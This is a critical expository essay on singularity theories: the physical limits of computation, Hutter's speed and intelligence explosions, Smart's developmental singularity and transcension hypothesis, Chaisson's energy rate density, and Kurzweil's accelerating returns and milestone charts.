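2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Bekenstein reached it by thinking about black holes. If an object held more information than this, someone could lower it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. For one kilogram within a radius of one metre, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the bound comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits.

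Real matter would stop far below that ceiling. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd estimates that an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could hold about 10³¹ bits. Even that would require turning all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Storing one bit per atomic nucleus, which is much less far-fetched, would give about 10²⁵ bits. A one-kilogram laptop with a one-terabyte drive stores roughly 10¹³ bits, so its capacity would have to double some 40 times to reach one bit per nucleus.

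The physicist Rolf Landauer derived the limit on **erasure**. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer that uses one watt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Erasure releases heat because physical processes don't destroy information at the microscopic level. A bit erased from memory has to go somewhere else, normally into the random motion of molecules.

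This limit does not apply to reversible operations, which Landauer showed need not release any heat. NOT is reversible because its input can be worked out from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out every computation using only reversible steps. Smart may have had this in mind at Stanford, where Chou's notes cite Landauer for the view that computation has no minimum level. But real computers make errors, and correcting an error means getting rid of unwanted information, which releases heat. Lloyd calculates that his laptop would overheat if it made more than one error in about 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate it would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

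Reversible computing doesn't help with speed either. A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state reliably distinguishable from the old one, so a computer can't perform more than 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd notes that the computer can return the energy afterwards, but it must have the energy while it works. Parallel processing doesn't raise the total, because a thousand logic gates sharing the same energy each run a thousand times more slowly. If all the mass-energy of one kilogram is used for computing, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd puts the limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter, with its atoms intact, at about 10⁴⁰.

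How many doublings does that leave? Hutter reports estimates of the human brain's capacity of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. For a one-kilogram computer that already runs at 10¹⁶, the calculation is:

- Ratio to the ordinary-matter limit: 10⁴⁰ / 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴
- Doublings: log₂(10²⁴) = 24 / 0.301 ≈ 80
- Time at two years per doubling: about 160 years

If all the mass were used for computing, there would be about 115 doublings, which would take 230 years. Both counts are slightly too high, because one arithmetic operation takes many elementary logical steps. If it took 10,000, each count would fall by about 13 doublings. Lloyd made a similar estimate of 250 years from the computers of 2000, but thought it highly unlikely that the exponential trend would last that long. He calls Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, a law of human ingenuity rather than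 of nature.

In Solomonoff's sequence, by contrast, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and eighty doublings would take just under four years. But the sequence would fail well before the eightieth. The 59th doubling would have to be complete in about a fifth of a nanosecond, in which light travels less than seven centimetres. That is too short for a signal to cross a ten-centimetre machine, let alone for anyone to rebuild it.

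These are limits per kilogram, so a civilisation could go on adding computers. But it can't spread faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and so, roughly, does the matter in it. Cubic growth is the case where φ is below 1, and any exponential eventually overtakes it. Physics therefore rules out computation that accelerates for ever, on any substrate, but allows a small machine to become about 10²⁴ times faster. Hutter similarly thinks the laws of physics probably prevent a strict mathematical singularity, but that present computers are so far from the limits that the result could still reasonably approximate one.

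### A sped-up society from inside and outside

An increase of that size would be a speed explosion, which Hutter defines as a rapid increase in computational resources. He defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. To examine whether a speed explosion would cause an intelligence explosion, he imagines a society of intelligent programs, perhaps simulations of scanned human brains, living in a virtual world. The outcome depends on how the extra computing power is used.

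Suppose a whole virtual world speeds up evenly, including the minds in it. The inhabitants would notice only if they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. In Solomonoff's sequence, the first doubling takes two years at normal speed, and the second takes one year at double speed, which also feels like two years to the inhabitants. Eighty doublings would last four years for people outside and 160 years of ordinary history for the inhabitants. If the doublings never ended, the inhabitants would have an infinite future within those four outside years. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time by their own clock, but a distant observer never sees them cross the edge.

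If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, none of them gets smarter. The society might still become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubts that this gain would continue without limit, and sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

He also finds an intelligence explosion implausible in a society with a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this. Better algorithms can get much more out of the same hardware, and nobody has shown that the room for such gains is small.

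People outside the society would see something else, depending on how its computing power grows. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient at computing. At first, outsiders could record events and replay them slowly. If the society ran ten million times faster than they do, one second of its history would take them nearly four months to watch, so they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record events, and they could measure only coarse properties such as temperature. Hutter also argues from information theory that an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise.

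In an outward explosion, the computers stay as efficient as before but take over more and more matter. An inward explosion would be a curiosity to outsiders, but an outward one could kill them, because they would soon be competing with the computers for resources and would probably lose. Hutter thinks outsiders might flee for a while, until the expansion became too fast to escape.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. Inhabitants of the virtual society would feel that life was going on at its usual pace, and outsiders would see noise. He asks whether an explosion that nobody experiences has happened at all. His argument works best for a society that keeps to itself. Outsiders who received working medicines or machines from the society could judge its abilities by the results, even if its internal traffic looked like noise, just as people can see that a chess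 program beats them without following its calculations.

### Whether more computation means more intelligence

Speed and intelligence are partly linked. A mind that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think between events and should make better decisions, but it receives less new information for each hour of thought. A doctor who could study one X-ray for a year would probably notice more than in a minute, but would eventually need another test to learn more. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information, though he considers this less clear than the limit on how much information a mind of fixed power can use.

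The effect of extra computing power also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a modest computer can find a perfect strategy, so further speed is useless. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game to the end would take far more computation than is feasible. Extra speed therefore always helps, but only a little. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so an exhaustive search needs about 35 times as much computation, or roughly five doublings, to look one move further ahead. All 80 of the doublings calculated above would add only about 16 moves, eight for each player. Good programs do better because their algorithms ignore most moves.

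Hutter notes that many AI methods improve with more computing power up to a point and then level off short of the best possible result, especially in realistic problems that require learning. On such problems, a speed explosion would produce the same suboptimal result sooner.

Hutter makes the question precise with a definition he developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. AIXI would need infinite computation, so no computer can run it exactly, but real machines could get closer and closer to it. Intelligence defined this way has an upper limit, which seems to rule out an explosion.

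Hutter shows that whether intelligence explodes depends partly on the scale used to measure it. If perfect chess has intelligence 1 and a program's intelligence I equals the time t, its intelligence rises steadily from 0 and reaches 1 at t = 1, without an explosion. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola that goes to infinity at t = 1, although the program plays exactly the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but he notes that tiny differences near the top could decide who wins a competition for resources, much as fractions of a second decide a race.

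A ceiling on intelligence would matter little to humans if they were far below it. Hutter sees no good reason to think they are near it, since dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. In that case machines could become vastly more intelligent than people before they came anywhere near the ceiling. But he can't rule out that humans are already nearly as good at achieving their goals as anything could be. A society of machines with enormous computing power would then be cleverer than people but still comprehensible to them, and outsiders could follow its activity by watching recordings in slow motion.

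## Developmental singularities: convergence on denser computation

John Smart's developmental singularity hypothesis holds that intelligence on every suitable planet develops toward the physical limits of computing. It moves into smaller, faster and denser hardware until it resembles a black hole, and then perhaps helps the universe to reproduce. The hypothesis rests on the two broader of Smart's nested models, the informational computational universe and the evo devo universe.

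### Evolution and development

Smart uses "evolution" for change that branches out and that nobody can predict in detail, and "development" for change that repeatedly converges on the same result. Anyone who has watched enough similar systems can predict development, at least statistically. Evo Devo Universe, a research community that Smart and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded in 2008, draws the distinction in terms of information. According to its 2026 statement, evolutionary processes create new information in unpredictable ways. Developmental processes conserve information acquired earlier, and this information produces predictable stages, a life cycle and new copies of the system.

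Identical twins show both development and evolution in Smart's sense. They start with the same genes, look alike, mature at similar rates and tend to have similar lifespans, which Smart counts as development. Their fingerprints and the fine wiring of their brains differ because these depend on chance events among molecules and cells, which Smart counts as evolution. The two aren't perfectly separate. Smart's chapter in Dick and Lupisella includes a picture of identical twins with different builds, one of whom was malnourished at birth.

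Most biologists would not call a twin's fingerprints an example of evolution, because no population has changed. They would also normally treat natural selection as part of evolution, while Smart treats it as the joint product of evolution and development.

Smart tentatively suggests that about 95% of what happens in a complex system is evolutionary and 5% is developmental. One of his examples is a slime mould with about 13,000 genes, of which perhaps 2–3% direct its development. This ratio makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because if a predicted event fails to happen, Smart can say it belonged to the unpredictable 95%.

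### From the Big Bang to a black hole

The argument has four steps:

1. The universe both evolves and develops, as an organism does.
2. Its leading systems undergo STEM compression, using ever less space, time, energy and matter per computation.
3. Compression continues until computation approaches the density of a black hole.
4. Intelligence in that form helps the universe to reproduce.

Smart compares the Big Bang to a germinating seed. If the comparison holds, two universes with the same physical constants would be like identical twins. They would produce stars, planets and perhaps life on similar schedules, but nearly all the details would differ. Nobody can compare two universes, so Smart looks for convergence on Earth. Eyes and jointed limbs appeared independently in several lineages, and any animal that swims fast needs a streamlined shape. Like the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris,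 Smart expects many of the same solutions to evolve on Earth-like planets.

Fins converge because water resists motion in the same way everywhere, an explanation that doesn't require the universe to have a life cycle. An embryo develops predictably because it inherits its genes from a long line of ancestors that survived. Comparing the universe to an embryo therefore requires ancestral universes, and Smart's case for those rests partly on the analogy itself. The biological examples also come from a single planet, where all known life shares ancestors and much of its genetic machinery. Smart wants to test the claim with simulations and long experiments on fast-breeding organisms, such as Richard Lenski's work with bacteria. Such experiments could show how repeatable evolution is among Earth's organisms, but not among organisms with a separate origin.

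STEM compression combines density, which means packing more activity into a given space, time or mass, with efficiency, which means using less of each per computation. Smart traces the leading edge of complexity from matter spread through the whole universe to galaxies, stars, the thin living layer on Earth's surface, cities and then computers. For time, he compares nerve signals, which travel at about 150 kilometres an hour, with electronic signals, which travel near the speed of light, roughly ten million times faster. He suggests that at this ratio computers might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in 50 years. This assumes that learning speeds up as much as signals do, but a system with fast signals, such as a telegraph network, does not necessarily learn at all.

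For energy, Smart notes that each new kind of system holds its information with weaker bonds: nuclear forces in atoms, chemical bonds in molecules, and still weaker links between brain cells and in transistors. He tentatively puts black holes next, because gravity is the weakest binding force. This last step seems to break the pattern, because gravity is weak between two particles but overwhelms every other force in a black hole.

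Greater efficiency doesn't imply that a civilization as a whole gets smaller. If computers use half as much energy per operation but perform ten times as many operations, they use five times as much energy in total. A civilization could compress its machines while spreading across the galaxy, much like the outward explosion that Hutter describes.

Smart reasons that compression must have a limit, and that the limit is a black hole. He thinks, based on early estimates, that Earth's civilization could reach it within hundreds of years. An object becomes a black hole when it shrinks to a radius of 2GM/c², where M is its mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. For the Earth, this radius is about nine millimetres.

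A black hole's density depends on its mass. The radius grows in proportion to the mass, so the average density falls with the square of the mass. A black hole as heavy as a billion suns has an average density of about 18 kilograms per cubic metre, less than a fiftieth that of water. A one-kilogram black hole would be extremely dense, but according to Stephen Hawking's theory it would evaporate in far less than a trillionth of a second, so greater density doesn't necessarily make a better computer.

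Smart gives several reasons why a civilization might want this outcome. Lloyd calculated that flipping a bit in a black hole takes about as long as sending a signal across it, so memory access wouldn't delay processing. Clocks near a black hole also run slowly compared with distant ones, so a civilization there would see the rest of cosmic history pass quickly and could collect the last useful information from outside with little waiting. When galaxies merge, their black holes could merge and bring together civilizations with different knowledge. Smart's range for the number of civilizations in the Milky Way, the Andromeda galaxy and their small neighbours is two to two million.

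Because clocks run slower near a black hole, the civilization's computing would appear to slow down to anyone outside, which reverses the trend toward faster computation. An observer hovering just outside the black hole would see the universe sped up, but someone who falls in freely would never see the universe's whole future. Smart accepts that the civilization could not get back out, and describes the black hole as "a jail of its own choosing". Surviving the entry might take machinery smaller than atoms, which nobody knows how to build.

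The reproductive step builds on physicist Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection, in which matter that collapses into a black hole "bounces" and starts a new universe with physical constants slightly different from its parent's. Universes that make many black holes have many offspring, so their constants become common. Since stars make black holes, this could explain why the constants seem finely tuned for stars and the chemistry that depends on them. According to Smart, Smolin's team had tested 8 of about 20 constants in simple simulations by the mid-1990s, and the results suggested that our universe is tuned for a long life and many black holes.

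Smolin's theory doesn't require intelligence. The cosmologist Edward Harrison proposed in 1995 that intelligent life might create universes, and Smart adopts a modest version in which a civilization could change the next universe only slightly and couldn't carry its memories into it. Smart's version still requires intelligence to affect how many universes form or how well they turn out, and no known physics shows that it would. Smart calls the evo devo universe a "just so" story and says people should hold it "at arms length" until someone can evaluate it more objectively.

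### Ages that shrink towards 2060

Smart dated the trend in his Stanford talk. Chou's notes list a series of ages, the first starting 2,000,000 years ago and the last lasting only 10 years. The notes give starting dates for the early ages and lengths for the later ones, so the last column shows approximate lengths for all of them.

| Age | Figure in the notes | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid | 2,000,000 years ago | 1,900,000 |
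| Archaic | 100,000 years ago | 75,000 |
| Tribal | 25,000 years ago | 18,000 |
| Agricultural | 7,000 years ago | 4,000 |
| Empires | 3,000 years ago | 1,500 |
| Artifice (organised religion, prescientific inquiry) | 1,500 years ago | 900 |
| Scientific | 380 years | 380 |
| Industrial | 180 years (1770–1950) | 180 |
| Information | 70 years (1950–2020) | 70 |
| Symbiotic | 30 years (2020–2050) | 30 |
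| Autonomy | 10 years (2050–2060) | 10 |

The technological singularity follows in about 2060. The notes date the Scientific Age to 1500–1770, which is 270 years, but list its length as 380 years. That length fits a start in 1390, the date on another slide.

If the age that began in 1770 lasted 180 years and each later age lasts 40% as long as the one before, the lengths are 180, 72, 28.8 and so on. They add up to 180/(1 − 0.4) = 300 years, which puts the end in 2070. If each age instead lasts half as long as the one before, the total is 360 years and the end moves to 2130. The forecast therefore depends heavily on where a historian draws a few boundaries. Dating the Information Age from the telegraph or the World Wide Web, for example, would change both the ratio and the predicted date.

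Another slide divides the years from 1390 to 2060 into successively shorter cycles of 110, 100, 90, 80 years and so on, down to 10 and a final 10. A series that loses ten years at each step must run out whatever happened in history, so the end date comes from the pattern itself. For the years after 2050, the notes describe cycles of five, two and one years, and call this part a "caricature".

The nearest-term part of the forecast has held up fairly well. Smart expected people to talk to computers in ordinary language during the 2020s and 2030s, and millions of people now do. But someone could have predicted this from progress in software alone, without assuming a series of ages or anything about black holes.

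### Looking for civilizations that have gone inward

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, although many could have arisen. Smart's *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that advanced civilizations invariably leave the visible universe for black-hole-like environments. The paper makes these predictions:

- Radio, radar and television signals that leak from a civilization stop as it enters its technological singularity. Later, its planet and atmosphere disappear from optical view.
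- The inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the older civilizations were, has far fewer planets with signs of life than the rest of the zone.
- Young civilizations may broadcast briefly or engineer small parts of a few galaxies, but civilizations that resist going inward are very rare.
- Mature civilizations avoid sending one-way messages. A message would make its receivers more alike, and they would then have less to learn from one another when they merged.

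The lack of detected signals is consistent with the hypothesis, but also with a galaxy that has no other civilizations. Observing leaked radio signals stop would be a better test, if astronomers could find any. Suppose a million civilizations arose in the Milky Way at a steady rate over five billion years, and each leaked signals for 200 years. One would start leaking every 5,000 years, so an average of only 0.04 civilizations would be leaking at any time. Astronomers would probably hear nothing even if Smart were right. If they did hear a signal stop, the senders might have switched to cables or died out.

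The prediction about the inner galaxy is more useful, because astronomers can compare one region with another. But exploding stars are also a greater hazard there, and could leave fewer living planets even without transcension. Astronomers could run a sharper test by looking for the missing planets' mass. A planet crushed into a black hole would still pull on its star, but would no longer block a noticeable amount of starlight when passing in front of it. If astronomers found many such masses in systems whose other planets do block starlight, they would be hard to explain as ordinary dead planets. Finding none wouldn't rule out transcension, because Smart also considers the possibility that these objects travel to the galactic centre.

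Evidence of engineering across entire galaxies would count strongly against the hypothesis, since Smart expects such failures to go inward to be rare. He reasons by analogy with embryos, which fail less often as they mature. In human pregnancy, according to Evo Devo Universe's statement, the rate of spontaneous loss falls from 40% in the first week to 0.1% in week 42.

A reader named Alex challenged this comparison in a comment on Smart's 2021 essay on the website Centauri Dreams. Alex suggested that serious genetic defects kill embryos early, so the survivors were sound from the start. Smart replied that mature organisms also have better internal regulation, but that he wasn't sure which factor matters more. This affects the forecast because, if early deaths explain most of the pattern, a civilization that has survived so far isn't necessarily getting safer. The evidence also differs, since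 doctors can count failures across millions of pregnancies but nobody has followed a civilization to its end.

In the same essay, Smart says he believes that life based on machines is inevitable on Earth-like planets and that surviving networks become more ethical as they grow more complex. He acknowledges that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

### Metasystem transitions

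People can expect a new level of organisation without expecting a black hole. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin described metasystem transitions, in which several similar systems join into a larger one with a new mechanism that controls them. Single cells became animals in this way. Turchin saw the same pattern in behaviour: reflexes control movement, learning controls reflexes, thought controls learning, and culture controls thought.

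The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen applied the idea to people and computers connected by the internet, which he expects to form a "global brain". Smart's chapter cites both writers on evolution at every level from physics to technology. It also draws on Heylighen's account of stigmergy, in which individuals coordinate by leaving traces for others, as ants do with scent trails. People editing a shared encyclopedia coordinate in a similar way, without a central planner telling them what to write next.

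Metasystems often get larger at each new level, as from cell to animal to society, while Smart's computers get smaller and denser. Turchin's pattern has no last level, so it would still hold if STEM compression stopped or Smolin were wrong about black holes.

This makes the idea harder to refute but also less informative. It doesn't predict when the next transition will happen or specify how much control the larger system must have. The internet already influences what billions of people read and buy, but they can still ignore it in ways that a liver cell can't ignore the body's hormones. Whether the internet's influence counts as a new level of control depends partly on the definition. As with Smart's hypothesis, all the living examples come from one planet.

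### Energy as a measure of complexity

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson also follows one trend from the early universe to modern machines, but he doesn't think it leads to a destination. *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs a second (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule) and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its value is 2 ergs per second per gram. A houseplant's value is much higher because its mass is so small.

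| System | Ergs per second per gram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Recently evolved plants | about 10,000 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Laptop computer | 280,000 |
| Human society as a whole | 500,000 |
| Car | 1,000,000 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 2,000,000 |
| Newest fighter jet | 82,000,000 |

Chaisson prefers energy flow to information because scientists can't agree on what information means in systems as different as a star and a brain, and have even more trouble measuring it, whereas they can measure energy and mass in the same units for both. He suspects that information is another kind of energy, but says he can't prove it. His choice avoids a weakness in Smart's hypothesis, which gives information a central role without defining it.

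The drawback is that energy flow doesn't show what the energy achieves. Chaisson's values for computers are 64,000 for ENIAC in the 1940s, 320,000 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, 200,000 for a desktop in 1990 and 280,000 for a later laptop. The laptop was about as fast as early supercomputers and used only 60 watts, but its value is slightly lower than the Cray's. Energy rate density doesn't capture most of the gain in efficiency, which is half of what Smart means by STEM compression. Chaisson doesn't claim that the measure tracks intelligence, but he does argue that a modern jet is more complex than a computer, because it contains computers and much else.

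The values also depend on what one includes in the system. For society, Chaisson counts the 18 trillion watts that humanity uses, including the energy that runs cars and factories, but divides by only the mass of human bodies. Adding the mass of machines and buildings would lower the value considerably.

The choice matters even more for computers. Smart's chapter uses a figure of 10¹¹ for a Pentium II chip, taken from an earlier book by Chaisson. That is about 350,000 times the value for a whole laptop. Smart says computers exceed human culture by a factor of roughly ten million on this measure, but the two figures in his table differ by a factor of only 200,000. In Chaisson's later figures for complete machines, laptops rank below society as a whole.

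Chaisson's curve still shows a broad rise from galaxies to life and technology, and small changes in method would not remove the large gap between a star and a brain. The recent part is less secure. Chaisson plots society and machines on a graph with two logarithmic scales and reads the straight lines as exponential growth, but straight lines on such a graph indicate power laws.

Chaisson uses "singularity" to mean any major evolutionary milestone. He thinks a technological one is near, but considers it "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones, including the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language. He finds no purpose in cosmic evolution, and thinks chance makes its future course unpredictable. Machines might dominate people, merge with them or live alongside them, and his data can't show which. He considers coexistence plausible because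 plants and animals adapted to one another without either taking over.

This view of the cosmic pattern is reasonable, but it offers people limited comfort, because a transition that looks ordinary on a 14-billion-year graph could still be the last one humans live through.

### Replies and concessions

In its 2026 statement, Evo Devo Universe responds to the criticism that writers simply choose stages that seem to speed up. It says that dozens of scholars, using many different models, have found acceleration in life, culture and technology on Earth. It accepts that the choice of stages can be arbitrary, warns against confirmation bias, and asks researchers to test many definitions of complexity and of a transition. Testing many definitions seems the right remedy. Agreement among dozens of scholars is weaker evidence than it seems if they choose from the same famous events.

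The statement also concedes that change slowed down in early cosmic history. Protons and neutrons formed within microseconds and the first atomic nuclei within minutes. The universe took about 300,000 years to become transparent, 100 million years to form stars and a billion to form galaxies. Smart (2009), in *Evo Devo Universe?*, had already described this slowdown and placed the acceleration in the second half of the universe's history. According to the statement, the accelerating pattern is debatable even for the early history of life and becomes "quite robust" only with the first large animals, 575 million years ago, which limits it to about the last 4% of the universe's history.

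The statement replies that embryos also slow down early in their growth. But if slowing and speeding up both count as signs of development, neither is much evidence for it.

According to the statement, explosions and jet engines have a high energy rate density without being obviously complex in the way living things are. It still describes the measure as useful for the major transitions, as an indication of a system's "metabolism".

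The statement's most ambitious argument is about why change accelerates. In animals, self-reinforcing processes often bring about something irreversible, and many of them are part of reproduction, including ovulation, fertilisation and birth. The statement therefore suggests that the acceleration of intelligence might be a sign that the universe is preparing to reproduce. It calls this hypothesis speculative, with good reason, since its own list of self-reinforcing processes includes blood clotting and nerve impulses, which also accelerate to a point of no return but don't produce offspring.

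## Accelerating technological change and the record of milestones

In its core form, the claim that technological change accelerates holds only that each change speeds up later change. It doesn't require black holes or a universe with a life cycle. The strong form, that people can date inventions in advance from smooth curves, assumes much more, as Yudkowsky's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, has to assume that those machines won't speed up chip design.

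Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the strong form. His case combines a general law, a small mathematical model of computing and charts of historical milestones.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that most forecasters expect the current pace of change to continue, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. He offers the law to explain why the pace keeps rising, and applies it to every evolutionary process, biological or technological. It has four main steps:

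1. Each stage of progress supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers had computers work out many details of the next design.
2. Success attracts resources. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it and on improving it.
3. Each particular technology follows an S-curve and levels off, and then a new one takes over. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios.
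4. With better tools and growing resources, the growth rate itself rises.

Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

The third step is the weakest. Kurzweil reasons that as a technology matures, research money flows to its possible successors, which makes a successor more likely. But money can't produce a successor if none is physically possible. His history of computing also has the same selection problem as Smart's list of substrates.

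According to the law, evolution increases order, meaning how well information fits a purpose. In *Celebrating: 15 Year Anniversary of the Book The Singularity Is Near*, a reissue of earlier essays, Kurzweil (2020) distinguishes order from regularity, quantity and complexity. The sequence 010101 is regular but provides no new information after the first few digits. A recording of radiation from space contains information, but doubling its length does not increase its order. A new scientific theory may replace several old ones, which reduces complexity and increases order.

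This definition works well for one purpose at a time. A programmer can score a stock-picking program by the money it makes. But that program's profits, a beetle's survival and a theory's accuracy have no common scale, so nobody can check whether order has grown exponentially across all of evolution. In practice, Kurzweil measures what he calls returns, such as computing speed per dollar.

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He bases this on his claim that the rate of paradigm shifts, or fundamental changes in approach, doubles every decade. He seems to count 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. This applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about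 14,800 years. The difference hardly matters, but neither total means much until someone defines a year of progress.

Kurzweil's article *Reinventing humanity* expresses the same idea differently, estimating that 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years from 2000 and the next 20 years' worth only seven. If each period were half as long as the last, progress would become infinite in 2028, as in Solomonoff's sum. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the successive periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink by a smaller proportion each time, and their total has no limit.

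### Knowledge, computing power and spending

The mathematical model starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. As Sandberg restates it:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Combining these relationships gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where W is knowledge. Here φ = 1, so both quantities grow exponentially. This result depends on strict proportionality. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of computing power, φ would be ½ and growth would be slower than exponential.

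Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge now depends on total computing power, which is N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂NW, with N = N₀e^(rt)

The proportional growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, so it rises exponentially too. If k stands for c₁c₂N₀, the solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(k/r)(e^(rt) − 1)]

This is an exponential of an exponential. Both Kurzweil's essay and Sandberg's summary give a slower curve, in which the exponent grows as t², but that curve doesn't solve the equation. The error doesn't affect the formula Kurzweil fitted to real machines, which is a double exponential. In that formula, the doubling time for speed per dollar falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000.

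Sandberg asks why spending should grow independently of knowledge. If better computers make the economy richer, people can spend more on computers. In the simplest case N is proportional to W, which makes dW/dt proportional to W², the hyperbolic case. The table compares the three assumptions, with knowledge starting at 1 and initially growing by about 7% a year.

| Years | Constant spending | Spending doubles every ten years | Spending proportional to knowledge |
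|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 14.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | no valid value |
| 30 | 8 | 1,097 | no valid value |
| 40 | 16 | 3.3 million | no valid value |

In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify making the growth of knowledge depend on a power of knowledge greater than 1. He suggested n·log(n) instead. If a network's users double, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only a little. Like Ord's x·log(x), this kind of growth never becomes infinite. Kurzweil also thought infinite information too unlikely to accept, so his singularity is a period of extremely fast but finite change.

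### How the milestone charts were made

For the longer history, Kurzweil used data that the physicist Theodore Modis had collected to study complexity. Modis explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that he gathered 302 events from thirteen or fifteen lists of major turning points (the chapter gives both numbers). The lists included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, one from the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Modis sorted the events into time buckets that get longer further back, and treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. The resulting 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

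Modis acknowledges weaknesses in the lists he used. Only twelve were independent. He made one from his own guesses and had to add the dates to another, relying heavily on the other lists for both. Most lists covered only part of history, and specialists favoured milestones from their own fields. Only Sagan's list covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century and included dates.

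The buckets may also create the appearance of acceleration. If each bucket is, say, three times as long as the next more recent one, and every second bucket contains a cluster, the milestones will get closer together towards the present. Random clumps in the data could produce this pattern, as could real turning points.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the earlier event happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line. For example, events 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago would form such a line. The gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, each 90% of the time between the earlier event and today. The gaps shrink towards zero at the present, whatever year that is.

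The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, and "The Singularity Is Always Near" cited the result as a criticism. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because a straight line supports a forecast only when the time axis is linear. He is right, since a logarithmic axis that counts years before the present can't show future dates. But that also means the chart can't date a future event, and at best it shows that the gaps between past milestones got shorter.

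### Acceleration that comes from the list

Whether a list of milestones shows acceleration depends on how people choose the events. Suppose exactly one important thing happened every year for the past thousand years. A writer lists all ten events from the last decade, one in ten from the 90 years before that, and one in a hundred from the 900 years before that. The gaps between entries are a hundred years at first, then ten, then one. Important events seem to have become a hundred times more frequent, even though they happened once a year throughout.

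Milestones can seem to crowd together near the present even if the writer listing them forgets nothing, because the writer may count the whole Agricultural Revolution as one event but list the telephone, radio, television and the web separately. A writer with the same habits in 1500 would have found events crowding together just before 1500. Old lists of great events could therefore provide a test. If the crowding always comes just before the list was written, it probably reflects the writers' memories more than history.

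Modis himself concluded that fading memory alone could explain the whole exponential pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the internet was.

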